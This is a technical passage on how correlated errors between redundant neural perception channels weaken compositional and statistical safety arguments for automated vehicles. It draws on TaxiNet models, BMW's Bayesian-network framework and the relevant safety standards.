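The best result, D-BAT's, comes from a test in which the researchers made the ordinary networks' shared feature useless. Only Nagao and Machida's result comes from driving scenes. FCOS and SSD were the least correlated of their 21 pairs, so a developer who picks two different designs in advance should expect a weaker result.

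Halving the joint failures of two networks can still leave them far from independent. For example, if each network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, then after halving their joint failures they would still fail together about 50 times as often as independent networks.

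## What happens to a compositional proof when component errors are correlated?

Redundant networks will probably keep some correlated errors no matter how developers train them. A proof that the whole car is safe has to allow for these correlations wherever it multiplies failure probabilities, but not in the many steps that only add them or involve no probabilities.

### Where independence enters

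An assume-guarantee proof chains contracts so that each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. If every contract always holds, correlated errors don't matter. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) describes "perception contracts", which limit a vision system's error tightly enough for the rest of the proof to work. A contract that allows a position error of one metre covers a network that places every object a metre too far to the left in every frame.

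But every perception system sometimes misses something, and Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that a contract-based proof gives no measure of safety once a component breaks its contract. Engineers can instead give each contract a failure probability.

Suppose that perception, planning and braking each violate their contract in at most one encounter per million, and that the car is safe if all three contracts hold. The car then fails in at most three encounters per million, however the failures are related, because adding the three rates counts an encounter twice if two stages fail in it. When every stage has to work, positive correlation makes the system safer because the failures fall in fewer encounters. If all three stages always failed together, the car would fail in at most one encounter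 per million.

Redundancy is different. The table sets out a small proof for a car with a camera channel and a radar channel, either of which can trigger braking for a stationary obstacle. (The figures are hypothetical.)

| Step | Claim | Fails in at most | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The camera channel reports the obstacle from at least 60 m away | 10⁻³ | Test of the camera channel |
| 2 | The radar channel reports it from at least 60 m away | 10⁻³ | Test of the radar channel |
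| 3 | At least one channel reports it from at least 60 m away | 10⁻⁶ | Steps 1 and 2, **if the misses are independent** |
| 4 | After such a report, the planner requests full braking at once | 10⁻⁷ | Test of the planner |
| 5 | After such a request, the car stops within 60 m | 10⁻⁷ | Test of the brakes |
| 6 | The car stops before the obstacle | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Sum of steps 3, 4 and 5 |

The claim depends on step 3, the premise that the two channels fail independently. Without it, steps 1 and 2 show only that both channels miss the same obstacle at most once in 1,000 obstacles, and the limit in step 6 becomes about 830 times higher. A failure correlation of 0.01 would make the figure in step 6 about nine times higher. Proof-checking software wouldn't find the problem, because the proof is logically valid even if this premise about roads and sensors is false.

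### Misses in successive frames

Engineers also assume independence when they multiply error probabilities over time. A detector may process ten frames a second, so a designer can argue that missing an object in one frame is harmless because the detector will find it in the next.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects in each frame, and the car is in danger only after five misses in a row. If misses are independent across frames, the probability of five in a row is 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. Now suppose that 1% of objects are so unusual that the detector misses them in every frame, and that it misses the others 9.1% of the time. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of five misses in a row is slightly over 10⁻², about a thousand times higher.

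Misses can also come in bursts, for instance when a passing cyclist briefly hides the object. The table compares the three patterns.

| Pattern, with an average miss rate of 10% | 5 misses in a row | 10 in a row | 20 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent frames | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Bursts, in which half of all misses lead to another | 6 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% of objects always missed | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |

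Waiting for more frames helps with bursts, but not with objects that the detector never recognises. Eckhardt and Lee described the same cause of correlated failure in separately written programs, which correspond here to successive frames of one object. In the last row, the correlation between misses in any two frames of the same object is only about 0.09. A detector's average miss rate doesn't show which pattern its misses follow.

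### A safety case for stopped cars

Werling and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 for being vague about how to break down a vehicle-level risk target into component targets. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a safety-case template for this step in *The missing link*. The template divides the probability of a crash caused by perception errors first by hazard and then by conditions such as crowded scenes, until the remaining claims concern single frames.

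Salay and colleagues use the example of a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second. A tracker keeps track of each object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. They calculate from physics and simulation that losing the stopped car for another five frames could interrupt braking long enough to cause a crash. They therefore treat an approach as dangerous if the detector misses the stopped car in at least 14 frames, consecutive or not, out of a maximum of 55.

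If the frames are independent and the miss rate is *p*, the probability of a dangerous approach is at most the sum, for *k* from 14 to 55, of

(55 choose *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

Salay and colleagues measured *p* on frames from KITTI and added a margin for sampling error. The last column of the table gives the limit without assuming independence. Approaches average at most 55*p* misses, and a dangerous one has at least 14, so at most 55*p*/14 of approaches can be dangerous.

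| Scene | Frames tested | Missed | Upper limit on *p* | Dangerous approaches, if frames are independent | Dangerous approaches, under any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 26% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 43% |

Weighting the independent results by how often each kind of scene occurs gives a total of about 10⁻⁴. Suppose the detector misses one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame because of the car's shape. This adds 10⁻³, which makes the total 11 times higher. But the miss rate per frame rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, far less than the 1.5-point margin that Salay and colleagues allow for sampling error in ordinary scenes.

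In their conclusion, they consider the independence assumption appropriate for typical cars, but acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. They propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars.

The template already lets the formula vary with the cause of the errors. In Salay and colleagues' example, rain makes a detector misplace an oncoming car independently in each frame, whereas a reflective surface causes the same error every time. Treating the rain errors as independent is probably too optimistic, because the intensity of the rain hardly changes between frames, even though the individual drops do. The errors may be independent only at a given intensity.

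### Steering an aircraft along a taxiway

Perception errors can also affect the sensor's next input, because the vehicle moves in response to them. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses this feedback in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and a controller steers based on those estimates.

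The researchers grouped the possible distances and headings into a few classes and counted how often TaxiNet confused one class with another on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, TaxiNet classified 67.5% of the images correctly, 30.4% as pointing left and 2.1% as pointing right.

They use these rates in a Markov model, where the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. At each step, the model randomly picks an estimate using the rates for the aircraft's true position, then applies the controller's response. A program calculates the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the line or turns by more than 35 degrees.

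In this model, one error affects the chance of another only by moving the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. The published rates imply about a 27% chance that it wrongly turns right in the first step. From its new position, it has about a 3.7% chance of turning right again and exceeding the 35-degree limit. The model therefore gives about a 1% chance of both errors. If they have a common cause, such as a shadow that misleads TaxiNet in both positions, the chance of both could be as high as 3.7%.

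The model also treats errors in distance and heading as independent, although both estimates come from the same image. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention this as a simplification.

In a second version of the system, a monitor checks TaxiNet's internal values and accepts 82.1% of the images. If the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of rejections in a row. With a limit of three, the modeled probability of stopping at a given step is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. If whatever caused the first rejection is still in view, that probability could be as high as 17.9%. Stopping is meant to be safe, so correlated rejections would mainly make the system less useful.

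Păsăreanu and colleagues assume a fixed distribution of images and independently drawn samples. They call relaxing these assumptions "a challenging but important task".

### Models that relax some of the assumptions

Watson and colleagues did part of this by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. The researchers built a separate Markov model for each lighting condition and calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the line over two successive periods of 20 steps. The table gives the worst case when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead.

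| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row is equivalent to using one set of error rates for all the images. The two accuracies and TaxiNet's overall accuracy of 70% imply that about 57% of the images were dark. If each run were entirely bright or entirely dark in that proportion, the average probability of error would be at most about 33%. Ignoring the persistence of the lighting therefore hardly changes the average here, probably because TaxiNet makes so many errors in the dark, but it hides an 18-fold difference between bright and dark runs.

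Watson and colleagues also prove a limit for lighting that changes in any order from one period to the next. Suppose a condition on the aircraft's probable position holds at the start of a period. If the period then causes an error with probability at most ε, and the condition holds again at its end whenever there was no error, *k* periods cause an error with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 1% and ten periods, this is 9.6%. The formula multiplies probabilities without requiring the periods to be independent, because ε limits the risk in each period given that all the earlier ones went well. Within a period, however, the model assumes that the lighting and the aircraft's position fully determine the error rates. It doesn't represent a tyre mark that causes the network to make errors in several successive images.

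*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty about the error rates themselves. Its model of a car braking for a stationary obstacle gives each distance band a range of possible detection rates instead of a single one. The range allows for sampling error and for changes in the detection rate within the band. To be 95% confident that all of, say, 20 ranges are correct, the developer sets each range at 99.75% confidence. This step sums the ranges' chances of being wrong, so it doesn't assume that their errors are independent.

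A program then calculates the car's safety using the worst values in these ranges at every step. The result therefore still holds if one miss makes the next more likely, as long as the new miss rate stays within the range. Objects that the detector always misses need a very wide range, though. In the example where these make up 1% of objects, the probability of a miss rises from 10% in the first frame to 18% after one miss, 59% after two and 94% after three. A range that included all these values would make the safety result almost worthless.

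Peper and colleagues use similar ranges and then test whether those ranges still fit data from a new environment. This gives the developer a degree of confidence that the original safety result applies there. But their model draws the environmental conditions afresh at every time step, so it doesn't represent a fog bank that lasts for several minutes. They also suggest summarising the fit by its median over all the system's states, which can be high even if the model fits nearly half of those states badly.

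A Markov model could represent persistent misses by adding a variable that records whether the object is typical or unusual and stays the same throughout the encounter. This at most doubles the number of states. Estimating the miss rates is harder, because the developer needs recordings that follow individual objects from frame to frame and include enough unusual ones.

### Rain on the sensor and on the road

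One condition can also affect different stages. Rain can shorten the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthen the distance it needs to stop. Salay and colleagues note that poor visibility from rain or snow is probably more common when the road is slippery, so their template doesn't require the two to be independent.

In a hypothetical example, a car travels at 108 km/h, and 10% of its encounters with obstacles happen in rain. It detects an obstacle from 120 metres away in dry weather and from 80 metres in rain. It needs 60 metres to stop on a dry road and 90 metres on a wet one.

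| Detection distance | Stopping distance | Result | Probability, if independent | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 60 m | Stops in time | 81% | 90% |
| 120 m | 90 m | Stops in time | 9% | 0% |
| 80 m | 60 m | Stops in time | 9% | 0% |
| 80 m | 90 m | Hits the obstacle at 36 km/h | 1% | 10% |

The car can cope with either a short detection distance or a long stopping distance, but not both. An engineer who measures the two distances separately and assumes they are independent underestimates the crash rate by a factor of ten.

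A contract with a fixed distance avoids this error. Suppose perception must report the obstacle from at least 85 metres away, and the brakes must stop the car within 85 metres. Each contract fails in 10% of encounters, so adding the failures gives an upper limit of 20% on the crash rate. This limit is conservative, since the true rate is half that. It still depends on realistic tests, because someone who tested the brakes only on dry roads would conclude that they never fail.

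### Three ways to repair the proof

One repair is to use contracts that adapt to the conditions, as Cassel and colleagues discuss for sensors. In the rain example, perception would guarantee a detection distance of 120 metres in dry weather and 80 metres in rain. The brakes would guarantee a stopping distance of 60 metres in dry weather and 90 metres in rain. When engineers combine the contracts for rain, they can see that the stopping distance exceeds the detection distance. They can also calculate that limiting the car to about 102 km/h in rain would let it stop within 80 metres.

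Separate teams can still develop and test the components, but they must agree on a definition of rain. They also need data for every combination of conditions, and five factors with three levels each make 243 combinations. The car has to recognise the condition if its behaviour depends on it. Errors may still be correlated within a single category, as in the example of thin and dense fog.

Another repair is to replace step 3 of the proof with a joint contract guaranteeing that at least one of the two channels reports the obstacle in time in all but one encounter per million. The planner and the brakes keep their own contracts, but the camera and radar teams cannot establish the joint guarantee separately. They have to test both channels on the same encounters and revisit the result whenever either channel changes. If they rely on testing alone, they also lose the reduction in test distance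 that was a main reason for dividing the system.

The developer can also assume the worst possible dependence. This needs only the separate failure rates, so the teams can keep working independently. Where all the stages have to work, the assumption loosens the bound on system failure only slightly, because the failure probabilities still add up. For redundant channels, it usually removes the benefit of having more than one. In Salay and colleagues' example, it raises the limit on dangerous approaches in ordinary scenes from about one in 87,000 to one in four.

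| Repair | Extra evidence | What teams can still do separately | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts for each condition | Failure rates in each condition, and how often it occurs | Develop and test every component | Dependence within a condition remains |
| Joint contract | Joint failures of the channels | Develop each channel, but not verify the pair | Testing may take as long as for the whole system |
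| Worst-case limit | None | Develop and test every component | Usually gives no credit for redundancy |

A developer can combine contracts for each condition with worst-case limits. Suppose a camera misses 0.01% of obstacles in clear weather and 10% in fog, a radar misses 1% in both, and 1% of encounters happen in fog. The camera misses about 0.11% of obstacles overall, so the worst-case limit on both sensors missing an obstacle is also 0.11%. Calculated separately for each condition, the limit is 0.01% in clear weather, which is the camera's miss rate, and 1% in fog, which is the radar's. The weighted average of these limits is about 0.02%.

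This gives the developer a 5.5-fold benefit from the radar without assuming independence, because each sensor is better in different weather. If the developer also assumed that the sensors' misses were independent within each kind of weather, the result would be about 0.001%, which is 18 times lower still.

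## How can a safety argument account for dependence?

Assuming independence probably gives a second channel far too much credit, while assuming worst-case dependence usually gives it none. There are three main alternatives. Some engineers remove every shared cause they can find and treat the channels as nearly independent. Others estimate the dependence that remains and include it in the risk calculation. The strictest alternative is to give redundancy no numerical credit beyond what joint tests of the channels have shown.

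### What each position claims

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, accept that full independence may not be justified, but they expect camera, radar and lidar errors to be only weakly dependent because the sensors work on different physical principles. In their example, a perception system is allowed one dangerous error in a billion hours. Testing the complete system would take about 2 billion hours, but testing each of three independent sensors would take only about 1,000. Weak dependence would increase the 1,000 hours, but they think the saving would still be large. Mobileye makes a similar argument for multiplying its channels' failure probabilities.

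Werling and colleagues think that using sensors that work on different principles can reduce shared influences on performance but not eliminate them. They therefore consider it essential to model the dependence.

The argument for counting only joint tests in a safety case is that independence and low correlation are hard to prove. Butler and Finelli considered subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much testing as proving the whole system safe. On this view, if two channels have faced 30,000 obstacles without both missing the same one, the tests support only the claim that their joint miss rate is below one in 10,000, at 95% confidence, even though the true rate may be much lower.

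### BMW's framework step by step

BMW's method for its Level 3 system models the dependence separately for each hazardous scenario, such as a stopped car that partly blocks the lane. A scenario can be a common cause of failure. For example, radar and lidar both sometimes fail to separate a stationary object from the background, so the engineers estimate each channel's performance specifically for stationary objects.

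A team first screens for factors that affect performance. Experts list the candidates, and the team tests them on a track with dummy targets. The team keeps the raw sensor data to replay through later versions of the software.

In the paper's example, four factors might affect how far away a channel detects the stopped car: the car's sideways offset, its angle, the speed of the approaching BMW, and rain. The team first changes one factor at a time while keeping the others at their low setting. After 100 runs, only offset and speed seem to matter. The team then tests all 16 combinations of high and low settings in 96 runs and finds that the angle matters too.

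The data are artificial, so we can see why the first experiment missed the angle. With each factor coded as −1 (low) or +1 (high), the formula behind the data is

*y* = 3 + *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 2*x*₂*x*₃ + noise

where *x*₁ is the offset, *x*₂ the angle and *x*₃ the speed. At low speed, the two terms that contain *x*₂ cancel, so turning the stopped car has no effect. At high speed they reinforce each other, and turning it lowers *y* by 8. The first experiment only ever changed the angle at low speed, so repeating it would not have helped.

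Screening normally removes weak factors, but Werling and colleagues keep those that affect several redundant channels. Suppose a condition arises in 1% of encounters and raises the miss rate of each of two otherwise independent channels from 0.1% to 2%. The condition increases each channel's overall miss rate by only about a fifth, but it makes joint misses about five times as common.

The engineers next draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It lets them write the joint distribution of all the variables as a product:

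*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *f*(*x*₁ | its causes) × … × *f*(*x*ₙ | its causes)

They can estimate each term from a different set of data, so they don't need one dataset that covers everything. In the example, arrows run from the stopped car's angle and offset, and from the BMW's speed, to the detection distances of the camera, lidar and radar channels. Those three factors are the only link between the channels, so the model treats the channels as independent once the factors' values are fixed.

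The factors may also depend on one another, so the engineers fit a joint distribution to data from customers' cars. They fit each factor's distribution separately and then add a copula, a function that describes how the factors vary together. For instance, stopped cars that intrude further into the lane tend to have a larger offset. The example uses a Gaussian copula, which makes very extreme values of two factors almost independent unless the factors are perfectly correlated. This copula may therefore underestimate how often two extremes coincide.

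To model the channels themselves, the team re-enacts the scenario 1,000 times under conditions drawn from this distribution. For one sensor, the listed factors explain about 48% of the variation in detection distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the rest enters the model as independent noise. The model treats complete failures to detect the car as independent too, unless the engineers have identified a common cause in the design. BMW supports this by training the channels on separately collected datasets and checking the training tools for errors. (The paper prints failure probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, but its formula gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the simulation used the printed values, it underestimated double failures about 100-fold.)

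A program then simulates 100,000 encounters, drawing the factors and a detection distance for every channel each time. Two of the three channels must request braking, so the car reacts at the middle distance. The program uses that distance to calculate the collision speed and then the probability of an injury. The result is a 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ probability of a severe or fatal injury per encounter, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of driving. This one scenario is more than seven times as dangerous as all human driving in the same example.

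The paper gives a margin of about 20% either way, but that covers only the randomness of the simulation, not errors in the network itself, such as the omission of an important arrow.

Finally, a sensitivity analysis shows which inputs contribute most to the risk. In this example, the main one is the BMW's speed, because at higher speeds all three channels detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to brake. More accurate control would hardly reduce the risk. The fleet data show that cars stop between lanes because the neighbouring lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the BMW may drive than the traffic beside it.

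### Factors nobody listed

The network can't contain a factor that no expert proposed. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no method that can be said to identify every hazard, and that developers may overlook whole scenarios. BMW reduces this problem by restricting the product to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A robotaxi in a city would encounter far more possible factors.

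An unlisted factor may still account for part of the 52% of variation in the test data that the listed factors don't explain. But the model draws this unexplained variation as noise, separately for each channel. If dirt on the road delays detection by both the camera and the lidar, but nobody has listed dirt as a factor, the simulation will treat the two delays as unrelated.

Engineers can check whether the model omits a shared factor by comparing the channels' residuals, the differences between measured and predicted detection distances. If the camera and the lidar both detect the car later than predicted in the same runs, they probably share a factor missing from the model. Werling and colleagues describe a similar pattern within one camera system, where errors in position and speed stayed correlated after the model had accounted for the listed factors. They suggest modelling such residuals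 with another copula. This check doesn't require complete failures, which are rare, but it can only reveal factors that varied during the tests. If every target was an upright, undamaged car, the residuals provide no evidence about overturned lorries.

After release, BMW monitors its customers' cars for surprises. In one example, a team reviews every emergency stop a car makes after a fault or after the driver fails to take over, and disables the system on stretches of road where the stops cluster. The team will find some unlisted factors this way. But if all the channels miss an obstacle, the car may not detect anything wrong, so the team would have to learn of the miss from a crash or from a driver who braked.

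### How correlation changes the test plan

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same group as the 2018 one, calculates how many test hours a given correlation adds. In its example, a system uses two-out-of-three voting among identical sensors and is allowed at most one dangerous error per 10 million hours. The developer wants to be 95% sure of meeting this target after a test without errors.

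For correlations of 0.01 and above, the paper uses a beta-binomial model. At each moment, the model draws one error probability at random and applies it to all the sensors, which then err independently. This is Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty, with a beta distribution for the difficulty. The table gives the paper's results for correlations of 0, 0.0001 and 1, plus two rows calculated from the same model. Cao, Jaber and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.4 on nuScenes, for much less reliable networks.

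| Correlation between sensors | Each sensor may err once in | Test hours without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 3,000 hours | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 300,000 hours | 570,000 |
| 0.4 | 7.4 million hours | 14 million |
| 1 | 10 million hours | 19 million |

The figure of 40 hours also depends on what counts as a coincidence. The paper divides time into measurement cycles of 0.05 seconds, and two errors coincide only if they fall in the same cycle. If errors within the same second counted as coinciding, independent sensors would need about 180 hours.

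These hours cover testing the sensors and assume the developer already knows the correlation. Berk and colleagues leave open how to show that the correlation is low, and expect this to take more testing than the sensors themselves require. The 2018 paper adds that redundancy can be lost temporarily, such as when a camera works poorly at night. The developer might then rely on three sensors 80% of the time and two the rest.

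A validation target is the amount of testing a system has to pass, such as a distance driven without a dangerous error. If the system has redundant channels, the developer can derive a smaller target for each channel from the system's target. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) review this approach and nine other ways to reduce road testing in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving*. They credit the idea to an annex of ISO 21448 and to Berk and colleagues.

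According to the review, the saving is easy to calculate, but the result is invalid if the developer overlooks a failure mode that the channels share. Combining separate tests into one level of confidence for the whole system is also hard, and the analysis requires detailed knowledge of the system's internal design. Betschinske and colleagues nevertheless see no major gap that would prevent developers from using the method. That seems generous while nobody has an easy way to establish the correlation. They also conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road testing.

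### Finding joint failures

The most direct evidence is a count of the encounters on which channels fail together, but good channels have very few joint failures. In BMW's 1,000 re-enactments, the three channels missed the stopped car zero, one and two times, so two channels could have missed it together at most once.

Cars on the road provide far more data. A manufacturer can have them save a recording whenever two channels disagree, then study what caused the disagreement. If spray caused many of the misses by the camera alone and many by the lidar alone, it probably also makes both miss the same obstacle sometimes. The cars won't save recordings of those shared misses, because the channels agree.

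The nuScenes data show how misleading this can be. The camera network alone found 8.6% of the labelled objects, the lidar network alone found 22.4%, and both found 37.8%. Without labels, an engineer who assumed independent misses would estimate the share that both missed as

8.6% × 22.4% ÷ 37.8% ≈ 5.1%

The labels show that both networks missed 31.2%, six times as many.

Berk and colleagues (2018) propose a more general version of this calculation. They treat the presence of an object as unknown and infer each sensor's error rates from how often each combination of detections occurs across a fleet. The inferred rates are accurate only if the model of dependence between sensors is adequate, so the method can't establish whether the sensors are independent.

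Some joint misses can be found later. If both channels first report a pedestrian at 20 metres, software can trace the pedestrian back through the recording and find that both should have reported them at 60. A driver braking for something the system ignored may also indicate a joint miss, and a few cars with an extra reference sensor can detect misses that no one noticed.

Developers can also create a suspected common cause on purpose. Werling and colleagues mention adding an error, such as a wrong speed for the car, to recorded data before replaying it through the software. Suppose a certain speed error makes both channels brake too late in 200 of 1,000 replays, and fleet data show that the error occurs in one encounter in 100,000. It would then cause a joint failure in two encounters in a million. The developer can make this estimate without observing a joint failure on the road, but only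 for a cause that someone already suspects.

### What the standards ask of learned components

ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, allows separate validation targets for channels that can each do the task alone. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the developer must either show that the channels share no failure modes, including identical functional deficiencies, or include the dependence in the statistical model. Two networks that both fail to recognise an overturned lorry because they never learned to would not meet the first condition, even if they run on separate computers.

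ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning and shifts the focus from code to data and tools. BMW cites it when discussing its separate training datasets and its checks on the training tools. But Werling and colleagues point out that it assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into an error rate for each AI component. Doing that for two redundant networks requires first deciding how dependent they are.

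Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which covers the safety of automated driving systems. The draft suggests about as much real-world test driving for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems, which a driver supervises. A Level 3 system has to be safe without that supervision, so much of the evidence has to come from other sources, and an argument from redundancy is an obvious candidate.

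UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. It lists what the case has to address but doesn't prescribe a method or a numerical pass mark. A developer who relies on two networks being independent therefore has to persuade an assessor that the evidence for their independence is good enough.

### Can anyone bound the unlisted causes?

The three positions differ little on causes that engineers know about, since everyone would remove those or estimate their effect. They differ on the causes that nobody has listed. Let *u* be the probability that such a cause defeats both channels in a given encounter. Then

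P(both fail) ≤ P(both fail for a reason in the model) + *u*

Engineers who claim near-independence consider *u* negligible after a thorough search. BMW's network leaves *u* out of the calculation, and the company relies on monitoring to discover what the experts missed. Engineers who count only joint tests accept only the upper limit on *u* that those tests provide, about 3/*N* after *N* encounters without a joint failure.

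This limit can easily make up most of the total. If the model gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the developer has run 30,000 joint encounters, *u* could be as high as 10⁻⁴. Halving the modelled risk would then lower the total by only about 2%.

A conservative prior offers a compromise. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that *u* is at most one in 10 million, and has no opinion about the other 10%. The developer assigns that 10% to whatever value of *u* would make the final result worst. A very frequent cause would have shown up in the tests and a very rare one does little harm, so the worst value is about one in 30,000, roughly the limit of what 30,000 encounters can reveal. The average value of *u* after the tests is then at most about 1.4 in a million. If the reviewer were only 50% confident, it would be about nine in a million. (These are averages over the reviewer's uncertainty, so they aren't directly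 comparable with the 95% limit of 10⁻⁴.)

The reviewer's confidence therefore matters a great deal and needs its own evidence, such as the team's record. If shared causes were discovered after each of the team's last three analyses, 90% confidence would be hard to defend.

Engineers can also look at how often new causes still appear during testing. Suppose they trace 200 late detections to their causes, and six of the causes appear only once. A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is that about 6/200, or 3%, of future late detections will come from causes not yet on the list. This gives a rough measure of how complete the list is, but it doesn't show how many of the missing causes would affect both channels. It also assumes that future conditions resemble those in the test, and a software update or a new type of vehicle can introduce a cause that no earlier test could have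 revealed.
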